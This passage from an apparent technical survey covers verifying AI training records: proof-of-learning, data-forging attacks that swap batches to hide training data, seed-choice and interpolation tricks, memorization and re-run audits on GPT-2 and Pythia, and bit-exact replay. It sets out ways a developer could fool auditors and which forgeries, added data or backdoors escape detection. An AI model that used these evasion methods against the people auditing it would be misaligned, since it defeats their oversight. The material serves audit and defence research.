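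So few checks are enough because the paper assumes that a developer cheats only to save computation. A developer who falsifies one stage out of 1,000 escapes a single check 99.9% of the time. By the paper's payoff formula, the risk of being caught reduces the developer's expected profit by only about 0.3% of the training cost. Cheating is profitable if the altered model is worth more than that to the developer, for example because it contains a useful backdoor. With 50 checks, that threshold rises to about a fifth of the training cost. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may benefit from an incorrect model. They suggest adding methods that detect anomalies in training, but leave the details to future work.

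Their scheme also has to motivate the auditors. If developers never cheat, an auditor can save money by approving every log without checking it, but then developers can cheat safely. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma. To solve it, they have developers train a random selection of stages with one of two alternative seeds. These stages, called flags, are still valid training, and auditors earn money for finding them and identifying the seed. This weakens the checks somewhat, because a developer who passes off a false stage as a flag has about a 50% chance of going undetected if five honest auditors check that stage.

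Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on small image-recognition networks with 1,000 stages and 50 checks. Each auditor needed 6.1% of the training time to check an honest log, or about 30% in total for the five auditors. The auditors caught almost all the partly forged logs, each of which had false entries for at least a tenth of its stages.

### Later attacks and repairs

Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in schemes based on re-running training. Other researchers had tried examining only the statistical properties of the checkpoints, but Chang and colleagues defeated that scheme by slightly modifying a known attack.

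Chang and colleagues propose a test for disputes over who owns a model. The auditor takes part of each claimant's log and creates synthetic data that would lead to similar training, then trains new models on that data and measures their accuracy on real examples. A forged log should yield poorer synthetic data, so the claimant whose data produces the most accurate models wins. In their experiments, the test resisted the earlier attacks, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal the training data. But it only compares rival claimants, so it can't show whether a single developer has left something out of its declared data.

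*PoLO* (2025) also addresses ownership. It uses a chain of watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the weights, and the watermark in each checkpoint depends on the previous checkpoint. The auditor checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy without re-running any training, which removes the tolerance and the choice of intervals that some forgeries exploit. This protection is inferred from the design rather than shown by experiment. Because the auditor no longer examines the dataset, valid watermarks don't show which data the developer used.

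Su, Yao and colleagues returned to re-running the training in *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. They report that attacks still get past the original distance check even with a checkpoint at every step. Their auditor compares gradients because comparing weights can miss deviations hidden by operations such as gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates. A single distance can also hide large changes to a few weights, so the auditor checks the whole distribution of differences, and each percentile must be below a limit. Su, Yao and colleagues based these limits on honest runs on ten types of graphics processor, then multiplied them by three for safety.

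The tests covered language, image-recognition and image-generation models. The limits were set from the first 100 steps and tested on the next 3,000. Even before the safety factor was applied, the method rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. It also detected every skipped batch, outdated gradient, undeclared drop in numerical precision and data change in the tests. A simulated attacker who knew the limits and kept every change within them could avoid detection, but the changes were too small to produce the intended behaviour in any of the tests. This is encouraging evidence that the method can withstand a strong attacker, but it doesn't prove that small changes can never accumulate into harmful behaviour.

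Su, Yao and colleagues don't try to detect changes that barely affect the gradients, or attacks on the optimizer's saved state. In their scheme the customer chooses the dataset and the recipe, whereas a developer auditing its own model would declare both itself. Like Zhao and colleagues, they rely on financial penalties to deter cheating. Suppose a hidden change is worth 100 times the cost of training, saves no computation and has a 5% chance of detection. By their formula, the developer would have to risk a deposit of about 2,100 times the training cost before honesty became the better choice.

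In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma assume a more determined attacker, who wants to falsify the record and controls the training program, data pipeline, memory and storage. Their system records evidence during training through hashing steps that take little compute. An auditor with the complete starting state can also check this evidence with little compute, but has to trust that the hashing steps were correct.

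## One set of weights, two claimed training sets

The forged logs of 2021 and 2022 described training that never happened. A developer who did train the model can start from a genuine log, keep every checkpoint, and change only the entries that name the data. If the altered log still passes every re-run, the re-runs can't show which of the two datasets produced the weights. Researchers call this data forging. Choi and colleagues meant to exclude it with their uniqueness requirement, under which honest training on a second dataset should not produce the same weights.

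### Two batches, one update

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts w for every number in the training data. Its error on an example x is (w - x)²/2, so the gradient is w - x. The weight starts at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Batch | Gradients | Mean gradient | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 8 and 4 | 6 | 9.4 |
| 3 and 5 | 7 and 5 | 6 | 9.4 |

A developer who trained on a batch of 2 and 6 can log 3 and 5 instead, and the re-run will match exactly, however strict the tolerance, because both pairs average 4 and so give the same batch gradient. If the batch had only one example, an auditor could work out its value, x, from the gradient.

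Forging is harder in a real network than in the toy model because the two batches must produce the same update to every weight, not just one. A forger therefore usually uses a batch whose update is close enough to fall within the verifier's tolerance.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this to question claims of machine unlearning, the removal of the influence of someone's data from a trained model. A developer could try to prove a deletion by retraining without that person's record and showing the training log. But it could also keep the old model and hand over the old log, with substitute batches wherever the record appeared. Three of the four researchers had helped design proof-of-learning. Its defence against thieves doesn't help here, because the developer has the genuine log and needs to fake only the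 steps that used the record.

A dataset D′ forges D if, for every exact log of training on D, batches from D′ can replace the logged ones without changing any checkpoint, and every step still passes verification within the tolerance. Two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other.

Large batches make this easier. If examples come from the same distribution, their average update settles around a common mean as the batch grows. Let σ² be the variance of single-example updates, summed over all the weights. The chance that a batch of b examples gives an update more than ε from the mean is then at most

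σ² / (bε²)

Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. For any tolerance above zero, the probability that two datasets from the same distribution are forgeable approaches 1 as b grows.

The batches may have to be enormous, though. If single-example updates typically differ from the mean by 0.01 and ε is 10⁻⁶, the bound gives no information until a batch has more than 100 million examples. The theorem also assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, so it suggests that one ordinary web page could stand in for another, but not that malware could pass for encyclopedia articles.

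Thudi and colleagues also tried a simple attack on LeNet-5, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. They drew random batches that left out the unwanted example and kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew every substitute from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

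### Denying that a record was used

Membership inference is one way to accuse a developer of training on a particular record. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, show how the developer could answer with a forged log that omits the record. They call such a log a proof of repudiation.

Kong and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and two networks with 1.5 million and 5.75 million weights on CIFAR-10. They trained for 20 epochs with batches of 100, and the forger chose each substitute from 200 random batches. Each record appears once per epoch, so removing one from the MNIST log takes about 4,000 gradient computations, a third of the 12,000 needed for training. They then shared substitutes between records to reduce the computation, so they could try to repudiate every record in the dataset.

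Kong and colleagues report valid repudiations for about 99% of the MNIST records and 88% of the CIFAR-10 records. They retrained the model on the substitute batches, which produced a second model with slightly different weights, and counted a repudiation as valid if membership tests gave the same verdict on both models. The percentages therefore don't mean that the logs passed an auditor's re-runs. They also partly reflect how weak the tests are, because a test that rarely detects any single record would also give the same verdict on both models.

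Counting how often each example appears wouldn't expose the forgery, because the forged batches drew on the dataset about as evenly as ordinary training does. But for logistic regression with one example per batch, Kong and colleagues prove that a developer can't use their method to repudiate an example that isn't a linear combination of the others, unless the model already predicts it perfectly. They expect outliers in general to be similarly hard to repudiate. The forgery also works only if the accuser doesn't know the size of the original dataset, since the forged one is smaller.

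Kong and colleagues consider a court case, where the accuser has to prove that the developer used the record, and a plausible alternative training history creates reasonable doubt. In an audit, the developer has to prove its claim, and the same ambiguity counts against it because a log that fits two datasets doesn't prove that either was used.

### Forged batches against hardware noise

A forger has to pass off an error of 10⁻⁶ as hardware noise, which may be even smaller. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text. They re-ran each logged step ten times and recorded the largest difference from the log.

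In 32-bit arithmetic, honest re-runs on the same graphics processor never differed from the log by more than about 10⁻⁶. For LeNet with batches of 1,000, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same processor and 10⁻⁷ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. The forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported for the same batch size and learning rate is therefore about 100 times the difference on the same processor.

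When Suliman and colleagues ran the published attacks themselves, the gap was often wider. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forger's error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in both 32-bit training and float16, a 16-bit format. In BF16, it was still about 100 times as large.

Replacing a single example left errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. Once a network predicts an example well, the example's gradient is tiny, and another easy example can take its place. Early in training, the gradients are larger and the attacks couldn't find a close match. Since each example appears in every epoch, the forger has to replace it early in training as well as late.

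Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool an auditor who sets the tolerance by careful measurement. This is good evidence for small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but weaker evidence for language models, which developers often train in BF16. In that format, the honest error reached 6 × 10⁻⁴, and replacing one example out of 100 gave an error of the same magnitude or about ten times larger. Larger batches would further reduce the effect of one example.

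The auditor also has to re-run the forged step, which a spot check will probably miss if the hidden document appears in only one.

Even for small networks, the right tolerance depends on hardware that the auditor may not have. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor with an RTX 4090 who measures noise of 10⁻⁸ for LeNet and sets the tolerance there. An honest developer who trained on a V100 could fail, because the difference between the two processors reached 10⁻⁶ in deterministic mode. That mode removed all error on the same processor but increased the difference between processors. If the auditor raised the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to be fair to the developer, a forgery as close as Thudi and colleagues' best could also pass.

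### When no substitute exists

An auditor with the original hardware, software and seeds can demand an exact match. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable by this standard. Baluta calls such a step collision-resistant, the property that lets a hash serve as a commitment. An auditor can check the conditions efficiently at a given checkpoint. Every checkpoint the paper sampled met them, including some that the earlier method of Thudi and colleagues had classed as forgeable. The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues allowed a small error at each step, while Baluta and colleagues allowed none.

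A training step can't be forged with a different batch of the same size if no example's gradient is a weighted sum of the other examples' gradients. Two different batches of the same size then can't have the same average gradient, because subtracting one average from the other would express some gradient in terms of the rest. A network with more weights than training examples can meet this condition, but the toy model can't, because each of its gradients is a single number and so a multiple of any other that isn't zero.

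Suliman and colleagues point out that these impossibility proofs cover attacks that take substitutes from the existing training data, but a developer could also invent examples. They therefore studied whether any other batch, invented or not, could give the same gradient in fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

With one example per batch and ordinary class labels, they prove that no second example can produce the same gradient. In the first layer, the gradient for each of a unit's weights is an input value multiplied by an error signal, and the gradient for the unit's bias (a constant added to its weighted inputs) is the error signal alone. So wherever that signal isn't zero, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the input.

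With larger batches, they prove that infinitely many substitutes exist if

d × b > h × (d + b)

where d is the number of values in each input, b is the batch size and h is the number of units in the first hidden layer. This can hold only if the layer has fewer units than the batch has examples. For 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels and a layer of eight units, the two sides are 25,088 and 6,528. Suliman and colleagues built a substitute for such a batch with an error of about 10⁻⁷, small enough to pass as hardware noise.

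But the equations treat pixels as arbitrary real numbers, while a stored image has only whole values from 0 to 255, so an auditor can reject a batch with impossible values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid substitute. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it may be computationally infeasible. Their analysis doesn't extend to language models.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) bounds the volume of the set of inputs a forger could use when the tolerance isn't zero. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of inputs whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d - r)/2). Here d is again the number of values in an input, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the input hardly affects the gradient. If d - r is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10 billion.

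A random draw from realistic data would almost never land in such a small set. Dixit and colleagues therefore expect forged examples to look unusual, so an auditor could find them with statistical tests on the logged data. The argument is strongest when the examples are invented and the tolerances are strict. It is weaker for Kong and colleagues' substitutes, which were real examples from the training set.

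### What exact replay leaves open

The forgeries researchers have carried out on real datasets mostly depend on the tolerance, so bitwise reproducible training would expose them at any step the auditor re-runs. Exact collisions are possible in principle, but no one in this field has found a practical way to produce them for a realistic network with valid data.

Identical records from different sources can produce an exact collision without any mathematical construction. Thudi and colleagues ask what happens if two people contribute identical records and one of them asks for deletion. Similarly, a developer could have a licensed copy and a pirated copy of the same book. Training on either copy gives the same weights to the last bit, so an auditor needs separate evidence of where the developer got the text.

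A developer can also carry out the training run that its forged log describes. It first trains privately on undeclared data, then picks declared batches whose updates imitate those from the private run, and trains a second model on those batches. If it releases the second model, every step in the log is genuine and passes an exact re-run. Kong and colleagues' retrained models were of this kind, with weights close to those of the original. The undeclared data isn't in the log, but it influenced the weights through the choice of batches. Thudi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which an attacker used only the order of ordinary training examples to slow learning or to teach a model behaviour that wasn't in the data.

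Proving that the computation was correct doesn't solve this problem, because the second run was also correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which presents a system for proving that a developer has removed data without revealing the data, treats forging as a separate attack. Its definition lets the substitute batch differ in size from the original, so the forger can also choose the batch size. Thudi and colleagues add that forbidding changes to a log isn't enough, since the developer can create a second log, and that a rule allowing only one training run would be hard to enforce. A more practical restriction is to fix the batch size and data order in advance by a rule the developer can't influence, so the developer can't choose batches to imitate an earlier run.

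## Proof-of-training-data tested on GPT-2 and Pythia

A developer who picks batches after seeing the weights can make one training run imitate another. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a rule that removes this choice, along with tests that need little compute to detect checkpoints the declared data didn't produce. Theirs was the first scheme in the proof-of-learning line of work to require the developer to prove which dataset was used, although Chan and colleagues had suggested using the 2021 log for that purpose four months earlier.

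### What counts as a proof

Choi and colleagues' definition requires the auditor to accept an honest log with probability at least 1 - δ₁ and to have at least a 1 - δ₂ probability of rejecting a log that declares a false dataset, whatever feasible computation the forger used. Both δ₁ and δ₂, which allow for hardware noise and unlucky spot checks, must be far below one half. A proof of training data would also serve as a proof of learning, because the size of the dataset shows how much computation the training took.

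The rule about data order is meant to meet the preprint's uniqueness condition, which is that honest training on a second dataset would not produce the same weights. The other tests are meant to meet its faithfulness condition by exposing checkpoints that the declared training didn't produce.

In the published version, Choi and colleagues concede that deep learning theory is not yet mature enough to prove the scheme secure against every forger. They replace the two conditions with four attacks: a second dataset that leads to the same weights, omitted data, added data, and false jumps between checkpoints. The evidence for the scheme therefore comes mostly from experiments with these attacks, and an attack outside the list could still succeed.

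The auditor's goal determines how large a difference between the declared and true datasets matters. A government that limits training computation cares whether the developer used far more data than it declared, while a regulator that requires safety training cares whether the developer left out some of that training.

### A seed that depends on every example

The developer must derive all the randomness in training from the data:

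1. Put the dataset in some initial order and hash each example separately.
2. Join the hashes, add a 32-bit random number r, and hash the result to get the seed.
3. Use a public random generator to turn the seed into the starting weights.
4. Use a second public generator to turn the seed into a shuffled order for the data.

As a formula, with H for the hash function and ∘ for joining strings, the seed is

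s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ ... ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The last examples in the shuffled order become a validation set, which the developer must not train on. The auditor repeats the four steps and checks that the log has the same starting weights and data order. The auditor needs only the hashes of the examples to do this, so the developer doesn't have to reveal an example until a test requires it.

Changing one bit of an example completely changes its hash. This changes the joined string and therefore the seed, so the generator produces an unrelated order. If a training run has 18 equal intervals between checkpoints, an example has only about a 1 in 18 chance of falling in the same interval under the new order.

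Suppose a developer trains on a dataset with one illegal document, then deletes that document from the dataset it declares. The rule gives the smaller dataset a different order from the one the model followed, so every later checkpoint would be paired with the wrong data. The rule has the same effect on Kong and colleagues' substitute batches.

It also blocks the altered images that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used to steer a forged log. To design such an image, the forger has to know the weights at the step where the model will train on it. But altering the image changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and all later weights. A forger could get around this with examples that push almost any model in the desired direction, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to make them.

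A developer who receives data in instalments can compute a new seed for each one. The instalments must be large, because the developer could try all 120 possible orders of a set of five examples.

The rule stops a developer from rewriting the data afterwards, but not from training on more data than it declares. The developer can compute the seed from an innocuous dataset, follow the required order, and insert undeclared batches between the declared ones. The formula also leaves out the training settings, so the developer can still choose the batch size and learning rate after seeing the order.

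### The freedom to try many seeds

The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data, but it also gives a dishonest developer about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Swapping two documents in the initial order gives another seed, so the total is even larger. Choi and colleagues assume that the hash function behaves like an ideal random function, in which case the only way to find a useful seed would be to guess and check. They acknowledge that no real hash function fully meets this ideal.

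A forger might look for starting weights that, when trained on the declared data, end up near an existing model's weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless for a large network. The units in a hidden layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements, and the usual ways of drawing starting weights make them all equally likely. If the arrangements are far apart, a few billion random starts have practically no chance of ending near a particular one.

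The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach about the same weights from any starting point. It is an open question which networks satisfy the assumption about distance.

Guessing a seed works better for modest aims. A developer might want certain documents near the end of training, because language models tend to remember what they saw late. About one seed in a million puts three chosen documents in the last 1% of the run, so roughly 4,300 values of r would work.

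An auditor could remove most of this freedom by choosing r after the developer has committed to the dataset. The blockchain seed in Zhao and colleagues' scheme has a similar effect.

### What a checkpoint remembers

Fixing the order is useful only if the auditor can tell whether the developer followed it. To check this without re-running all of the training, Choi and colleagues look for a trace that recent data leaves in a checkpoint. When a model trains on a text, its loss (prediction error) on that text falls by more than its loss on similar unseen text. Part of this gap then fades, so the gap for each interval's data should be largest at the checkpoint immediately after that interval.

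They measure how well a model with weights W remembers an example d as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set - loss on d

In the invented example below, the auditor samples texts that the log places in interval 7, between checkpoints 6 and 7.

| Checkpoint | Average loss on the validation set | Average loss on the sampled texts | Memorization M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
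| 7 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 3.17 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 0.03 |

The loss on the sampled texts is lowest at checkpoint 9 because the model is still improving on all text. Subtracting this loss from the validation loss removes the general improvement, and the result peaks at checkpoint 7, as expected from the log. If the developer had made up checkpoint 7 or trained on other data, there would be no reason to expect a peak there.

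The jump from one checkpoint to the next, here 0.06, shows the effect more clearly than the level. To test the data order, Choi and colleagues find the median jump for examples drawn from the whole dataset, then count how many examples from the declared interval exceed it. If the declared order is false, about half should. In that case, at least 60 out of 100 would exceed the median by chance about 3% of the time, so that result is weak evidence, but the chance of at least 600 out of 1,000 is less than one in a billion.

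A forger who already has a set of checkpoints could also try billions of seeds, score the resulting data orders against the checkpoints, and submit the one that fits best. The best of 4.3 billion random orders would typically fit as well as a single random order would about once in 4.3 billion tries. An auditor therefore needs the probability of a chance fit to be much smaller than that before accepting an order, which is possible with more samples. At 6,000 out of 10,000, the probability is below 10⁻⁸⁰, far too small for any search to find such a fit.

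A related calculation limits how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. By definition, 10% of validation examples have jumps in the bottom 10% for that set. Suppose only 1% of the examples that the model really trained on fall that low. If the developer skips 40% of an interval, the skipped examples behave like validation examples, and the share in the bottom group rises to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

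The auditor divides this figure by 10% and concludes that the developer skipped at most 46%. An honest developer's log would give a limit of 10%. Because the result is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to re-run the interval but doesn't prove cheating.

In the published version, Choi and colleagues state that the calculation assumes the developer skipped examples at random. A developer could instead skip texts that closely resemble others in the same interval. The model might then seem to have memorized texts it was never trained on, and the calculated limit could be too low.

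### Experiments with false logs

Choi and colleagues trained the smallest version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. The run had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 8.8 billion tokens, which is just under one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI has published the checkpoints and exact data order for the Pythia models.

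On honest GPT-2 logs, memorization of a piece of data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The pattern also appeared in a run with two passes through the data, and it disappeared when the researchers tested the checkpoints against a different random order of the data. It was clearer in larger models. For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it was visible in a sample of only 0.1% of the data and still clear at the last few checkpoints. For the model with 70 million weights, the jumps in memorization for trained and unseen examples overlapped closely by the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

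The researchers then simulated false logs with GPT-2.

| Kind of false log | Test case | Memorization test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | The log switches to a second run after checkpoint 9 | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly | Unusually large change in the weights |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Mixtures of checkpoint 5 and a later model | No peaks at the matching checkpoints | None needed |
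| Added data | 50% more web text, or 5% more from GitHub, in one interval | Nothing unusual | Larger change in the weights; mismatch on re-running |
| Removed data | 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | Higher limit on skipped data | Re-running would confirm it |

Gluing lets a developer present a model trained on undeclared data as the continuation of a legitimate run. Jia and colleagues had already shown that the join shows up as a large jump in the weights. The memorization test offers a second way to detect the join, without re-running any training, because the checkpoint after the join shows no memorization of the data that the log places before the join.

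A forger can hide the jump between the two models by inserting weighted averages of them. Choi and colleagues spaced these averages so that the validation loss followed the same smooth curve as in honest training. A memorization test on 1% of the data still detected the forgery, and the same attack failed on the 1-billion-weight Pythia model.

The forger's obvious countermeasure is to train each averaged checkpoint briefly on the data declared for it. Choi and colleagues raise this possibility in the preprint and expect the extra training to move the weights by a suspicious amount, but they report no test of it. The result therefore shows that the memorization test catches a forger who doesn't prepare for it, but it is much less certain whether the test would catch one who does.

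To test for removed data, the researchers sampled 1% of the examples and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The test's upper limit on how much data was skipped consistently separated honest intervals from those where the developer had skipped only 5% of the data. On honest Pythia logs, the limit was close to zero for the two larger models but too loose to be useful for the smallest. For the model with 1 billion weights, the limit was still only about 5% when the log had a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so a developer could save fewer checkpoints and the test would still be useful.

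### Added data and the cost of finding it

The memorization test can't detect added data, because the auditor can only measure the model's memory of texts the auditor knows about. In the GPT-2 experiments, even adding 50% more data in one interval did not visibly change the test's results. Instead, the auditor has to look at how far the weights moved.

Using four random seeds, Choi and colleagues added about 246 million tokens of web text or 25 million tokens from GitHub to the first, tenth or last interval, each of which covers about 492 million tokens. Both additions moved the weights further than in neighbouring intervals. A tenth as much GitHub text was enough because the rest of the training data came from a different source. Re-running the interval confirmed the additions, because the mismatch with the log was larger than hardware noise would produce. On the smallest Pythia model, re-running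 also revealed an addition of about 3% from the same source.

A developer can try to avoid the tell-tale jump by removing as much declared data as it adds, but this may raise the limit on skipped data. It can spread the additions over every interval so that none stands out, but re-running any interval could then expose them. It can also lower the learning rate for a while without reporting it, which makes the weights move less. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this without harming the model.

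Their full procedure combines cheap tests on every interval with a few re-runs:

1. Check that the log ends with the model's actual weights, and derive the seed, the data order and the starting weights from the declared data.
2. For each interval, test the data order, calculate the limit on skipped data, and look for sudden changes in the validation loss or in how far the weights moved.
3. Re-run every suspicious interval, plus some chosen at random.

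In a re-run, the auditor divides the distance between the new and logged checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions. Like Fang and colleagues' scaled tolerance, this prevents a forger from passing the check just by making tiny updates. Choi and colleagues don't say how to set most of the thresholds, which have to balance missed forgeries against unnecessary re-runs.

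The researchers estimate that the new tests take 1.3% as much computation as training. For a 1% sample, the auditor calculates losses on the interval's data at two checkpoints, on other training data and on the validation set. Each of these four calculations covers 1% of the data and takes about a third as much computation as a training update, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%.

This figure doesn't include any re-runs. With only 18 intervals, re-running one takes another 5.6% of the training computation, more than four times as much as all the other tests together. An auditor has to re-run some intervals to have any real chance of finding added data.

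### What escapes the tests

These tests are much better at showing that the developer used most of the declared data than at showing that it used no other data. A modest amount of added data in a few intervals can escape all of them. In the published version, Choi and colleagues conclude that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which may require only a few documents. The method also misses direct edits that change the weights only slightly, and such edits can also plant a backdoor.

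They also don't cover reinforcement learning, or any other training where the data doesn't exist in advance. The seed rule requires the complete dataset before the first step, but in reinforcement learning a model typically learns from its own attempts at a task, which it generates during training. If a model's post-training includes reinforcement learning, the seed rule can cover at most the earlier stages.

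The auditor needs access to the training data, weights and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the full files on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. If its hardware can't do this, it could ask the developer to re-run an interval and save more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating the request on shorter intervals until one is short enough for the auditor to check itself. Nobody had tested this idea when Choi and colleagues proposed it.

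All of this concerns a model the developer has disclosed. Finding a secret training run requires other methods, such as monitoring chips.

### Later tests on larger models

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that larger models also keep a measurable trace of their training order. They studied models with 1 to 12 billion weights from Pythia and OLMo, another family of language models with public training data. They wanted to help a developer prove that someone else's product uses its model. Their method calculates the probability the model assigns to each training text and correlates it with the text's position in the training order. Texts from late in training should have slightly higher probabilities.

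The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needed up to a million 64-token passages in some cases. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, and correcting for this by comparing each score with an independently trained model's cut the number of passages needed about tenfold. Unlike Choi and colleagues' tests, this one needs no checkpoints, only the finished model and the data order. Its false-alarm rate is exact if the developer shuffled the data at random, which a seed outside the developer's control would guarantee.

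The test also revealed what seems to be a false data claim. According to the documentation, EleutherAI trained a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on a text collection from which it had removed duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the model's memory instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, and a match this close would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor could use the same method to check which of two known datasets a developer used, even if the developer disclosed only part of the data, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

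But the same experiments show that a model's memory of the declared data is little evidence of whether other data was added. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had trained further on new data. In all but six, they could still detect the original data order, with a p-value of at most 10⁻⁸. In one OLMo model, they could detect the order of the first pass through the data even after training on another 544 billion tokens. A developer could therefore add a great deal of undeclared training at the end without erasing the expected trace of the declared data.

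Re-running could reveal that extra training, but the public Pythia files don't allow an exact re-run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) notes that they lack the optimizer's saved state, so its analysis had to leave out one of the optimizer's running averages and estimate the other. Outsiders can still test what these models remember, even without being able to resume training exactly.

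In 2026, Liu and Sharma compared the memorization test with their own system and confirmed that the test can't reliably detect added data. Their system re-runs a random 1% of the training steps. It also records a fingerprint of the weights at every step by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashing the result. An edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once. With the system, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

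In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system almost always detected text that was added, removed or replaced in amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which made many steps false. By the spot-check formula, an attacker who put all the undeclared text into a single step would have a 99% chance of avoiding a re-run.

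## OPEN-1B and training that can be repeated bit for bit

If honest runs match exactly on any chip, the auditor needs no error tolerance and can reject a training step if a single bit is wrong. The log can also be smaller, because the auditor can compare 32-byte hashes instead of stored weights and needs full checkpoints only as starting points for re-runs.

### Logging the rounding choices

Rounding differences between chips first appear in the last digits of a number. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to remove these differences before they grow. The developer trains in higher precision than the model needs (64-bit arithmetic in their experiments) and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits.

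Rounding alone does not always make the developer's and auditor's results match. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the developer's chip gives 2.4999 where the auditor's gives 2.5001. The developer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3, so rounding has made a tiny difference larger. The developer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

The auditor mustn't copy every rounding direction, though. If the developer's chip gives 3.0001 and the auditor's gives 2.9999, both should round to 3, the developer's down and the auditor's up, so an auditor who copied "down" would get 2. The developer therefore logs a direction only for values near a halfway point and marks the rest "ignore". The cutoff depends on how much two chips can differ in one operation, which Srivastava and colleagues estimated by experiment. The chips' results differed most for convolutions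 and least for normalization layers.

They trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The developer and the auditor got identical weights for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA processor. When the auditor rounded its results but didn't use the log, the two models diverged.

The main drawback is the size of the log. It has an entry for every number that every layer produces in the forward and backward passes. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte (3⁵ is 243, and a byte has 256 values). After compression, the GPT-2 log took about 20 MB for each training step. A step covered only eight passages of 64 tokens, so the log took about 39 KB per token. At that rate, a run of 400 billion tokens would need a log of about 16 petabytes, even for a model this small. Nearly all of the entries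 would be unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. But nobody can yet predict which values will need correcting, so the log has to cover them all.

The log also gives a dishonest developer some control over the final weights. If the developer knows which chip the auditor will use, it can find the values for which the auditor would accept either rounding direction, and choose the direction for each. Twenty such values in one step give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer could only pick from models trained with the right data and settings, and couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice. They also found that hardware differences changed the model less than a different data order did. This is similar to letting the developer try many seeds. Their argument holds only if the auditor refuses to copy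 a rounding direction when its own value is far from halfway, and they leave a full analysis of such manipulation to future work.

### Finding the first difference

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree about a run can find the step where their results first differed. Suppose each has trained for a million steps from the same starting weights, and their final weights differ. They compare hashes at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later; otherwise, they diverged by that step. Each comparison halves the range left to search. If the runs first differ at step 700,000, the hashes match at step 500,000, differ at 750,000, and match at 625,000 and 687,500. After 20 rounds, only one step remains, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A third party can then repeat that step to see who is wrong.

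Srivastava and colleagues use this search to guard against dishonest auditors as well as dishonest developers. Their auditor retrains the whole model, and to accuse the developer of cheating, it must show a judge the point where the two runs diverge. A developer who won't reveal a hash when asked fails the audit.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for clients with little computing power. The client gives the same training job to two or more companies and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who can be the client, identifies which company is at fault. The general method, refereed delegation, comes from earlier work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum on ordinary computer programs.

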